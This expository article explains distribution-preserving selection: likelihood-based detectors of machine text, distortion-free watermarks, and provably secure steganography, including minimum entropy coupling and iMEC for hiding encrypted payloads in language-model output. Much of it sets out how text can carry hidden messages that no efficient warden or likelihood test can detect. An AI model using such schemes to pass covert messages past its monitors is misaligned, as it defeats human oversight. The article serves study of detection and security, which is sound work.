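# Distribution-preserving selection: what undetectable watermarks and secure steganography imply for detecting optimisation by likelihood

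## Judging a text by its probability under a base model

Distribution-preserving selection means selecting texts for some purpose from those a language model could produce, so that the selected texts still follow the model's own probability distribution. The techniques come from cryptography. In steganography, a sender hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. In watermarking, the operator of a language model leaves a mark that only the holder of a secret key can find. Both bear on whether one can detect that a text has been shaped towards a goal from its probability under a base model. A base model has not itself been shaped towards that goal, and is typically trained only to predict text from a large corpus, so the shaped text might be expected to look improbable under it.

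### Sampling, surprisal and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) describes the procedure. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities given the prompt and the first token, and the software draws the second. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pure sampling draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Much software changes them first, for instance by top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step.

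The probability of a long text is a product of thousands of small numbers, which is awkward to handle, so the usual measure is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, in bits. Suppose that after the words "The weather today is" a toy model allows four continuations: "fine" with probability 1/2, "cold" with 1/4, and "wet" and "dull" with 1/8 each. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Many papers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of texts drawn from it. For the toy model it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

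KL divergence is the standard measure of how much another sampler, with probabilities q, differs from the base model, with probabilities p. It is the sum over all texts x of q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Two altered samplers show how it relates to surprisal. One always outputs "fine", and the other never outputs "dull" and adds that word's probability to that of "wet".

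| Sampler | fine, cold, wet, dull | Average surprisal under the base model | Sampler's own entropy | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Always "fine" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never "dull" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

In each row, the average surprisal equals the sampler's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model, as it does for any pair of distributions. The sampler that always outputs "fine" is furthest from the base model, yet its average surprisal is lower than the base model's. The sampler that never outputs "dull" also differs from the base model but has the same average surprisal, so an observer would have to count words to detect it.

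Mudireddy and colleagues proved that the surprisal per token of a long text sampled from a model converges to the average entropy of the distributions from which the software drew its tokens. Long sampled texts therefore fall within a narrow band of surprisal, and other texts can fall above or below it. In their experiments with two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, model-generated text stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. Under Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article was several standard deviations above that value. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were too probable and fell below the band, because the model had memorised them.

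### Improbability as evidence of optimisation

This section examines the idea that optimisation pushes towards outcomes that are rare by default, so that rarity is evidence of optimisation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quantified this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power*, using a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a baseline that gives each outcome's probability when nothing is optimising. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the total baseline probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred. If that total is one in a million, the score is about 20 bits. For text, the base model is a natural baseline.

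Yudkowsky held that this number can be used directly in Bayesian reasoning, since the more improbable a result is without an optimiser, the stronger the evidence for one. A reader correctly objected in a comment beneath the post that evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done. The measure gives only the probability of doing at least this well by luck, as a p-value does. If every optimiser under consideration would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though luck alone would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. The measure still indicates how far luck can explain a result, but concluding that someone optimised it requires a second hypothesis with its own predictions.

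*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on that second hypothesis. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores one bit per decision, the maximum for a two-way choice, and a mouse that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits. When the true goal is unknown, the measure can be extended to a class of candidate goals. However, its baseline is a uniformly random policy, which for text would be a stream of random tokens and far too easy to beat.

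### The exact string and the named goal

A text's improbability can mean either the surprisal of the exact string or the probability that a sample from the base model would do at least as well on some named goal, which is the quantity in Yudkowsky's measure. Every sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a surprisal of exactly 30 bits, so surprisal cannot distinguish a sequence that someone arranged from one that occurred by chance. But if the goal is to get as many heads as possible, a sequence with 25 heads stands out, because a fair coin does at least that well only about once in 6,200 attempts, which is 12.6 bits. The two quantities are equal only when no other sequence would do at least as well on the goal.

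Yudkowsky himself asks how anyone can know, when thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, that a mind did not want exactly that string. He answers with an idea from data compression. Supposing a goal is worthwhile only if stating the goal and then using it to describe the events takes a shorter message than describing the events alone. Stating an arbitrary 30-flip string as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the message gets no shorter.

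The same accounting applies to text. Suppose a company draws 1,023 descriptions of a kettle from a base model, each 200 tokens long, and publishes the one that sells the most kettles in a trial. The descriptions average 400 bits of surprisal, and most fall within 20 bits of that. If sales are unrelated to surprisal, the winner's surprisal is an ordinary draw from the same range, so an observer couldn't identify the winner by its probability. An observer who considered sales could see the optimisation. A fresh description from the base model would outsell the winner with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, because it would have to be the best of 1,024 equally placed candidates. This amounts to 10 bits of optimisation, and the KL divergence from the base model is somewhat smaller.

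An observer who does not know the goal could work through a list of guesses, but some may match by chance. If the list contains 1,024 unrelated goals, a description that nobody selected will score in the top 1/1,024 on about one of them, so a single hit of this size does not show that the description was selected. If the company publishes twenty descriptions, all chosen the same way, the evidence grows to around 200 bits, while the correction for testing 1,024 goals remains 10 bits.

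Real language models show the same split when reinforcement learning optimises them for correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared 16 answers from a base model with 16 from its trained version on each of two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under the base model, the trained version's answers had perplexities matching the lower part of the base model's own range. Two problems are thin evidence, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that answers to several benchmarks became steadily more probable under the base model as training went on. The toy sampler that always says "fine" shows how this can happen. Training usually lowers entropy, and if entropy falls by more than KL divergence rises, the answers become more probable under the base model on average.

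Success at the named goal easily distinguishes the two models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% per attempt. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model would average about 23 correct answers and the base model 12. By a binomial calculation, the base model would get 23 or more in fewer than one run in 500. The trained model's wording also distinguished it. It consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against the base model's 0.3. But most of the accuracy gain depended on changes at a small share of tokens, which carry little weight in an average over all tokens. Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the gain by letting the base model write and substituting the trained model's preferred token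 only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions.

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) supports the original intuition. It studies models tuned to human preferences by maximising a reward while penalising KL divergence from the base model. Ideally, such tuning multiplies each text's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Large collections of texts from the tuned model all have nearly the same average log-probability under that model, for the reason Mudireddy and colleagues give. Their average log-probability under the base model therefore falls linearly as their average reward rises. But this result only compares collections from one tuned model with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them has higher surprisal than is normal for the base model.

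Some researchers still treat high perplexity as a sign that training has added something. *SAGE* (2026) presents a training method meant to widen a model's exploration, with the working hypothesis that newly discovered ways of reasoning appear as high-perplexity outliers under the base model. On two geometry problems, models trained with this method produced more such outliers than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. This result is compatible with the other findings if surprisal tracks novelty. A model that has learned to do something the base model almost never does will produce improbable text, but a model that has learned to pick the best of what the base model already does need not.

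### Likelihood tests in present use

A likelihood test is any test whose result depends only on the text and the base model's probabilities. Such tests are most often used today to tell machine-written text from human writing, where unusually high probability, rather than low, is usually the reason for suspicion. The simplest detector described in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, averages the tokens' log-probabilities and treats a high value as a sign of machine writing.

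This average is a poor guide because it depends so much on the subject. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain sentence by a person can be more probable than a technical paragraph by a machine. Later tests try to correct for that. Some use each token's rank in the model's list of candidates, alone or combined with its probability. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and measures how the probability changes, and Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison with less computation by sampling alternative tokens. Other tests use the order of the values as well as their average. Lastde, one of the detectors compared in *C-ReD* (2026), treats the token probabilities as a time series, and SpecDetect takes their Fourier transform and adds up the energy.

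Wu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probability under a preference-tuned model and its probability under the base model it was tuned from, so that the difficulty of the subject largely cancels. They weight each log ratio by the token's surprisal under the tuned model, then standardise the sum against the values expected for tokens drawn from the base model. Across four benchmarks, the method reached an average AUROC of 92.4%, against 70.7% for plain likelihood. (AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one; guessing gives 50%.) False alarms matter more in practice than average AUROC because, as *NormDetect* (2026) notes, detectors flag some groups of human writers, such as non-native speakers, more than others. With false alarms held to 0.5%, the two-model test caught between 89% and 94% of machine texts on three datasets,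 compared with between 48% and 57% for Fast-DetectGPT.

These detectors pick up departures from plain sampling, which tuning and top-k sampling both cause. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) retested three of them on text from base models. On news text from Llama 3.1 8B, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.70 under top-k sampling but 0.20 under pure sampling, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The detectors are based on the assumption that machine text sticks to the more likely words, which is not true of text purely sampled from a base model.

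The same researchers offer a more exact test of whether a text came from a given model. At each position, the candidate tokens divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, arranged in order of probability, with each segment as long as its token's probability. The test picks a random point in the segment of the token that actually occurs. If the text is a pure sample from the model, these points are independent and spread evenly over the line, so a chi-squared test for uneven spread will expose a false attribution. On 10,000 tokens from Llama, scored with the comparable model Mistral 7B, the test put the odds against pure sampling from Mistral at more than ten billion to one.

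Likelihood tests can be very sensitive when the distribution has changed. But the theorem behind the last test also implies that texts with exactly the base model's distribution will pass at the same rate as honest samples, whatever the reason for choosing them. The kettle company would pass a check on surprisal, but an observer who thought to measure sales would catch it. Can someone select a text just as heavily without leaving a trace in either its surprisal or its score on any goal an observer could name?

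## What it means for selection to leave the distribution unchanged

A sender can select texts without leaving a trace in their surprisal, or in their score on any goal an observer could name, if the choice depends on random data that the observer lacks, called the secret key. The selection rule uses the key and often a payload, which is a hidden message for a receiver with the same key. Once the key and payload are fixed, the rule may allow only one text. The observer does not know the key, so for them the probability of each text is an average over all the keys the sender might have drawn. The selection is distribution-preserving if this average equals the text's probability under the base model.

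In symbols, let P(k) be the probability of key k, and let q(x | k, m) be the probability that the rule produces text x from key k and payload m. The selection preserves the base model's distribution p exactly if, for every text x and every payload m,

Σₖ P(k) q(x | k, m) = p(x).

Anything an observer computes from the text alone then has its usual distribution too. The kettle company could not raise its sales this way, because the selected descriptions would sell only as well as ordinary samples. Selection improves only the match between the text and the key or payload, which an observer without the key cannot check.

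### Two wordings and a secret bit

In the smallest case, a base model produces one of two texts, "We meet on Friday" or "The meeting is on Friday", each with probability 1/2. Alice wants to tell Bob whether to bring some documents (payload 1) or not (payload 0). They tossed a coin beforehand and both wrote down the result as a secret bit. Alice XORs the payload with the secret bit, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and uses the output to choose the text.

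| Payload | Secret bit | XOR | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | We meet on Friday |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The meeting is on Friday |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The meeting is on Friday |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | We meet on Friday |

Given the payload and the secret bit, the text is fixed, and its distribution is one bit of KL divergence away from the base model's. But the secret bit is a fair coin toss, so each wording appears half the time whichever payload Alice sends, even to an observer who chose the payload. Bob recovers the payload by XORing the wording's number with his copy of the secret bit. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for watermarks. The mixture over all keys can be undetectable even though the distribution under a particular key differs from the model's, and the key holder tests for that difference.

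Longer payloads work the same way. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, note that XORing a payload with a random key of equal length gives uniformly random bits, whatever the payload. A coupling can then use these bits to choose among texts of unequal probability without changing the texts' distribution.

The sender needs no key if the payload already looks like random noise. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, describe a method that uses two independent draws from the same source. If the draws differ, both orders are equally probable, so the sender puts them in alphabetical order to send 0 and in reverse order to send 1. If the draws are the same, the sender leaves them unchanged and they carry no payload. The kettle company could use this method to hide a bit in the order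 of two descriptions without knowing the probability of either. An observer could read the bits but could not tell whether they came from an encrypted message or from ordinary random sampling.

### Reusing the secret bit

Now suppose Alice and Bob keep the same secret bit for ten weeks, and Alice sends payload 0 every week. Each announcement on its own is still equally likely to have either wording. But all ten announcements have the same wording, which would happen in only 1 of 512 runs of honest sampling. Varying the payloads does not hide the pattern from an observer who knows them, because the wording changes exactly when the payload does. The pattern disappears only if the payloads look like fair coin tosses to the observer.

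Using a fresh secret bit for every announcement removes the pattern completely, but the key must then be as long as all the payloads together. The usual compromise is to stretch a short key with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. Alice applies the function to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses each output as the secret bit for one announcement. The three ways of handling the key give different guarantees for 1,000 announcements.

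| Guarantee | Secret key | Distribution of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact for one text | One random bit, reused | Each text alone matches the base model exactly, but patterns can appear across texts |
| Exact for many texts | 1,000 random bits | All 1,000 texts together match exactly |
| Computational for many texts | 128 random bits, stretched | The joint distribution differs, but no efficient test can tell |

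The short key cannot give an exact match, because for any given payloads it allows at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of wordings. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the payloads could try every key, and would almost certainly find that none of them produces an honest sequence. An efficient observer can't detect the difference, because any efficient test that detected it in the announcements would also distinguish the function's outputs from random bits. By definition, no efficient test can do that for a pseudorandom function.

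Exact claims about single steps therefore often come with a weaker claim about the whole system. The method in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) has zero KL divergence at every token, but its overall security is computational. The method is also built to prevent the reuse of randomness, which the paper identifies as a security flaw.

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that texts made with a repeated key can jointly match the base model's distribution only if the key has no effect on them, which leaves no watermark to find. In the paper's tests on 1,000 prompts, watermarks that preserve the distribution of a single text caused no significant change in quality when each prompt had one summary. With 100 summaries per prompt, two common schemes shifted a prompt's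 average perplexity by about 1.8 and 1.9, compared with 0.3 between two unwatermarked runs. When keys repeat, the summaries resemble one another, so even an average over 100 of them can be far from the usual value.

### The prisoners' problem and Cachin's definition

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the detection problem in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate prison cells and want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their messages only if nothing in them is hidden, and will punish both prisoners for any sign of a secret. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons recalls a solution that hid bits in part of each message's authentication code, the extra data that proves the message genuine. Detecting the hidden channel could be made as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

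Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined the problem statistically. The warden sees a message and must decide whether it is covertext (ordinary text) or stegotext (text with a payload). A system is ε-secure if the KL divergence between the distributions of covertext and stegotext is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Cachin computes this divergence by averaging log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over covertexts, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x as covertext and as stegotext. This swaps p and q in the formula given earlier, which makes no difference to perfect security.

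Cachin's scheme for a one-bit payload splits the possible covertexts into two groups whose total probabilities are as nearly equal as possible. The sender XORs the payload with a secret bit to pick a group, then draws a text from that group in proportion to the texts' ordinary probabilities. The toy weather model splits evenly, with "fine" in one group and "cold", "wet" and "dull" in the other. The sender uses each group half the time, so "fine" appears with probability 1/2, "cold" with 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the other two with 1/8 each, which are their ordinary probabilities. If the groups' probabilities differ by δ, the KL divergence is at most δ²/ln 2 bits.

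If the divergence is ε bits, a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of stegotexts. At ε = 0.1, that is 93% of them. But divergence adds up over repeated messages, so with n independent messages the best achievable miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−nε). For long sequences, Cachin divides the divergence by the length. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, warn that this can mislead, because the average per symbol can shrink to zero while the total keeps growing. Even a divergence of 0.001 bits per token adds up to 1,000 bits over a million tokens.

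Cachin also cautions that security depends on how accurate the assumed covertext is. Random-looking strings of bits are perfectly secure if the prisoners ordinarily exchange random bits, but a real warden would not allow that. Similarly, a text that follows the base model's distribution exactly cannot stand out from the base model's other texts, but it could still stand out from a particular person's letters.

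### The limit on every detector

A short proof shows how well any detector can do. Let p(x) be the probability of text x under the base model and q(x) its probability after selection, averaged over keys. A detector reads x and raises an alarm with some probability t(x) between 0 and 1. It may use surprisal, a trained classifier or a human judge. Its true-positive rate is the sum of q(x)t(x) over all texts, and its false-positive rate is the sum of p(x)t(x). The difference is

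true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σₓ (q(x) − p(x)) t(x).

This sum is largest when the detector always raises an alarm on texts with q(x) > p(x) and never on any others. It then equals the total of q(x) − p(x) over the texts that selection made more common. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which equals half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)| over all texts. No detector can exceed it, whatever its computing power.

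KL divergence in turn limits the total variation distance, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(D × ln 2 / 2), where D is the KL divergence in bits, taken in either direction. When D = 0, a detector raises the alarm on selected texts exactly as often as on honest ones. If half the texts are selected, it will be right half the time.

Cachin's scheme is imperfect if, for example, the two groups of texts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the base model but the sender uses each half the time. The best test on a single text flags it if it belongs to the less probable group. This test flags 50% of stegotexts and 40% of honest texts, and the difference of 0.1 is the total variation distance. The KL divergence is 0.029 bits, for which Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to just above 0.1. One text is therefore very weak evidence. But among 1,000 texts the observer would expect 400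 from the less probable group and find about 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations.

### Security against efficient observers

Exact security for many texts needs a very long key, so Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, required only that no efficient warden succeed in telling stegotexts from covertexts. In their definition, the warden queries a source that returns either stegotexts or covertexts, and must guess which. The warden may choose the payloads and the preceding conversation, and may draw ordinary covertexts for comparison. The 2009 journal version also allows the warden to look up the probability of any text, so its definition covers every efficient likelihood test.

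The warden's advantage is the difference between how often it raises an alarm on stegotext and on covertext. The system is secure if every efficient warden has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. A warden is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) still uses essentially this standard, with a language model's samples as the covertext.

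A simple steganographic scheme uses rejection sampling, in which the sender draws texts and discards unsuitable ones. Alice and Bob share a key and a counter. To send one bit, Alice draws a text and applies a pseudorandom function to the counter and the text, which gives 0 or 1. If the result matches the bit, she sends the text. Otherwise, she draws a second text and sends it without checking whether it matches.

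If the pseudorandom function were truly random, this scheme would preserve the distribution. The first text would match with probability 1/2, whatever its content, so a particular text x would be sent as a first draw with probability ½p(x) and as a second draw with probability ½p(x), for a total of p(x). A warden who could detect the scheme with the actual pseudorandom function could distinguish that function from a random one equally well.

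Alice has to stop after two draws to keep the distribution unchanged. In the original conference paper, Hopper and colleagues let her keep drawing until a text matched, up to as many times as the key had bits. That changes the distribution, because a text that failed once will fail again if she redraws it. Suppose that one wording has probability 3/4 and another 1/4. A random function is equally likely to make both match, neither match, only the common one match, or only the rare one match. With many draws, the common wording appears with probability close to ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 5/8, instead of 3/4. The full version of the paper corrects the error by limiting the scheme to two draws.

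The correction makes the hidden bit less reliable. Bob reads the right bit only 5/8 of the time when there are two equally likely wordings, and only about 3/4 of the time even when the texts are very varied. Alice therefore has to repeat the bit over many texts or use an error-correcting code. The 2009 version adds a scheme that hides several bits at once. It also gives the function a count of how often each text has come up, so that a repeated text has a new chance to match. Hiding 20 bits in one block takes about a million draws on average, and the paper proves that a general-purpose scheme that can only sample from the channel cannot do much better.

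Hopper and colleagues also proved that secure steganography has two necessary conditions. One is the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is a widely believed assumption, and it is also enough to build pseudorandom functions. Steganography needs them when the payload is much longer than the key. Anyone with the stegotext and the key can work out the payload, so given the stegotext, the payload's remaining uncertainty is at most about the length of the key. An ordinary text paired with an unrelated payload leaves all of the payload's uncertainty intact. The two kinds of pair therefore differ greatly in entropy, yet if the system is secure, no efficient test can tell them apart. This combination is possible only if one-way functions exist. A key as long as the payload removes the entropy difference, so the two-wordings scheme with fresh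 secret bits doesn't need the assumption.

The other condition is an efficient way to sample from the channel. If a secure encoder exists, running it with a random key and a random payload produces texts that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary ones, so the encoder is itself a sampler. This condition can be hard to meet when a person writes the covertext, because someone asked to write the same letter twice will remember the first attempt. It is easy to meet with a language model, because the sender can rerun the model from the same prompt with new random numbers.

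### Fluent, distortion-free and undetectable

A text can look fluent and have ordinary surprisal even though its distribution has changed in an easily detectable way. The toy sampler that never outputs "dull" is one example. Cachin gives a more extreme one, in which ordinary messages are random strings of bits with an even number of ones. The sender replaces the first bit with an encrypted payload bit, then adjusts the last bit to make the number of ones odd. At most two bits change and the payload stays secret, but the warden can detect every stegotext by counting the ones.

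"Distortion-free" is a stronger claim, but it usually concerns only one text at a time. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses it to mean that each response's probability, averaged over keys, equals its probability under the unwatermarked model. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for watermarks that no efficient test can notice in a single text, and calls the exact version "perfectly distortion-free". It reserves "undetectable" for watermarks that stay hidden from an efficient observer who can also query the watermarked model many times with prompts they choose.

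A distortion-free watermark can easily fail this last test. One well-known scheme draws its random numbers from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place for each response. If the list has 256 entries and the response is no longer than the list, each prompt has at most 256 possible responses. An observer who repeatedly sent the same prompt would expect an exact repeat after about twenty requests, even if unwatermarked samples almost never repeated. Wang and Shang conclude that this scheme and several other widely used watermarks are detectable. Their practical scheme kept perplexity close to that of unwatermarked text on two models, but they prove undetectability only for a separate, theoretical construction.

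## Hiding a message by coupling it to the model's choices

Cachin's two-group scheme is exact only when the texts divide into two groups of equal probability, and a language model's next tokens almost never do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues solved the problem for any distribution whose probabilities the sender and receiver both know. They also proved that every perfectly secure scheme has the same underlying form and identified the schemes that carry the most information.

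### One bit and one token

The sender first XORs the payload with a secret key of the same length, which gives a uniformly random ciphertext. The sender then picks tokens according to a coupling, which is a table of joint probabilities with a row for each possible ciphertext and a column for each possible token. The row totals match the ciphertext distribution, and the column totals match the model's token distribution.

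Suppose the ciphertext is a single bit and the model gives "fine" a probability of 1/2 and "cold" and "wet" 1/4 each.

| Ciphertext | fine | cold | wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, Alice writes "fine". If it is 1, she tosses a private coin to choose between "cold" and "wet". The bottom row is the model's own distribution, so an observer who does not know the bit sees each word exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. Bob can read the bit from the word with certainty, so the word carries one full bit.

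Most tokens are less convenient. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.1.

| Ciphertext | the | a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

For bit 0, Alice always writes "the". For bit 1, she writes "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time. The column totals are again the model's probabilities. If Bob sees "a", he knows the bit is 1. If he sees "the", which happens nine times in ten, he knows only that 0 is slightly more likely, with a probability of 5/9. On average he learns about 0.108 bits.

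Alice could also ignore the ciphertext and sample the word normally. That is a coupling too, with entries of 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. It is just as secure, but Bob learns nothing from it.

### The two theorems

A coupling induces an encoding rule if the rule draws the text for each ciphertext with the probabilities in that ciphertext's row, rescaled to sum to 1. By Theorem 1 in the paper, an encoding rule is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of ciphertext and covertext induces it.

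To prove this, let P(x) be the probability of ciphertext x, f(s | x) the probability that the rule turns x into text s, and p(s) the probability of s as covertext. Any rule defines a table with entries

γ(x, s) = P(x) f(s | x).

Row x sums to P(x), because the rule always outputs some text. Column s sums to Σₓ P(x) f(s | x), which is the probability that the stegotext is s. If the rule is perfectly secure, that probability equals p(s), so the table is a coupling. Conversely, if a coupling induces the rule, column s sums to p(s) by definition, so stegotext and covertext have the same distribution.

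The proof is short because the column totals restate the definition of perfect security. The theorem is useful mainly because it reduces the search for a secure scheme to a search among couplings, which are all secure and differ only in how much information they carry.

Theorem 2 concerns that amount. The information that the text S carries about the ciphertext X is their mutual information,

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S),

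where H stands for entropy and H(X, S) is the entropy of the pair, computed from the entries of the table. The length of the ciphertext fixes H(X). Perfect security fixes H(S), since stegotext must have the same entropy as covertext. The text therefore carries the most information when H(X, S) is as small as possible. A table that achieves this is called a minimum entropy coupling. For a receiver with the key, ciphertext and payload determine each other, so if all payloads are equally likely, the same amount of information reaches Bob about the payload.

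The formula gives 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit in the first example and 1 + 0.469 − 1.361 = 0.108 bits in the second. With ordinary sampling, the joint entropy in the second example rises to 1.469 bits, so the output carries no information about the message.

The second example uses only 0.108 of the 0.469 bits of entropy in the choice between "the" and "a", because a single bit is too coarse to match an uneven distribution. A 10-bit ciphertext has 1,024 equally likely values. A coupling can assign 921 of them to "the" and 102 to "a", and let the last one produce either word. The ciphertext then almost completely determines the word, which carries 0.468 bits, nearly all of the 0.469 available.

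### Finding a good coupling

Finding an exact minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. In their experiments, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a greedy approximation by Kocaoglu and colleagues. It pairs the ciphertext value that has the most probability left with the token that has the most left, gives the pair the smaller of these two probabilities, subtracts that amount from each, and repeats until nothing is left. This method produces both tables above.

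Each step subtracts the same amount from a row and a column, so the totals are exactly right however poor the approximation is. A bad coupling reduces the payload without weakening security.

According to Sokota and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Rossi proved that the greedy method's joint entropy is at most one bit above the minimum, and later work lowered that bound to about 0.53 bits. Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any fixed distance of the minimum, but the exponent in its running-time bound is far too large for practical use. These guarantees are of little help for a modern chat model, whose next token may have less than one bit of entropy. A loss of half a bit could be most of what such a token can carry, so the loss in practice has to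 be measured.

### Spreading a payload over many tokens

An 80-bit ciphertext has 2⁸⁰ possible values, far too many for the rows of a table. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore use iterative minimum entropy coupling, or iMEC, which splits the ciphertext into blocks of, for example, 10 bits. For each block, the sender keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of its 1,024 possible values given the tokens so far. All beliefs start out uniform. For each new token, the sender

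1. computes the model's next-token probabilities;
2. picks the block whose belief has the highest entropy;
3. computes a low-entropy coupling of that belief with the token probabilities;
4. draws a token from the row for the block's actual value;
5. replaces the belief with that token's column, rescaled to add up to 1.

Bob has the same model and prompt, so he can repeat every step except the fourth, where he reads the token from the text. At the end, he takes the most probable value of each block and XORs the result with the key.

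Suppose a block is a single bit and the model offers "the" and "a" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step. After one "the", Bob's belief that the bit is 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.556, and after two it is 0.617. An "a" among the first six tokens shows that the bit is 1. If all six are "the", his belief reaches 0.941, and a seventh "the" proves that the bit is 0.

The text keeps the model's exact distribution even after the beliefs stop being uniform. For an observer who has seen the text so far but lacks the key, the beliefs are the correct probabilities of the block values. Averaging the sender's choice of token over those probabilities gives the column totals of the current table, which are the model's next-token probabilities. Each token therefore has its ordinary distribution given the tokens before it, so the whole text has its ordinary distribution too. Sokota and colleagues proved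 this for a general family of iterative methods.

The method also extends to messages that are not uniformly random, such as English sentences with probabilities from a second language model. The coupling can then take advantage of some messages being likelier than others. But the texts match the base model exactly only when averaged over messages with the assumed probabilities, so an observer who knows or chooses the message could find a difference. Encrypting the message first avoids this.

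An observer can also compute all the beliefs in iMEC, because only the final XOR needs the key. As in Ryabko and Ryabko's method, the observer can read the ciphertext but cannot tell it from the random bits that ordinary text would give. However, if every text ended when the last belief settled, an observer who repeated the calculation would notice. The sender can avoid this by continuing with ordinary sampling until the model ends the text.

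### The 2023 experiments

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared iMEC with three earlier methods that come close to preserving the distribution.

Arithmetic coding treats the encrypted message as a number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities and outputs the token whose segment contains the number. It then divides that segment in the same way to choose the next token, and so on. With a truly random real number, this would be ordinary sampling. But a message of finite length can take only certain values, so the method rounds the probabilities. In a 16-bit example from *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, a token with probability 0.65 receives 42,599 of the 65,536 possible values, an effective probability of 0.650009. The rounding gets worse as the segments shrink.

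Meteor re-encrypts the message for each token to avoid reusing randomness, but discards any fractional bits of information. Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) divides the tokens into groups of nearly equal probability, as Cachin did. It preserves the model's distribution exactly only if the groups are equally probable.

The experiments used five sources of covertext. One was random noise with 40 equally likely symbols, and two were versions of the language model GPT-2 limited to its more probable tokens. The other two were WaveRNN, a speech model, and Image Transformer, which generates small images. Each run hid a random 80-bit ciphertext, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

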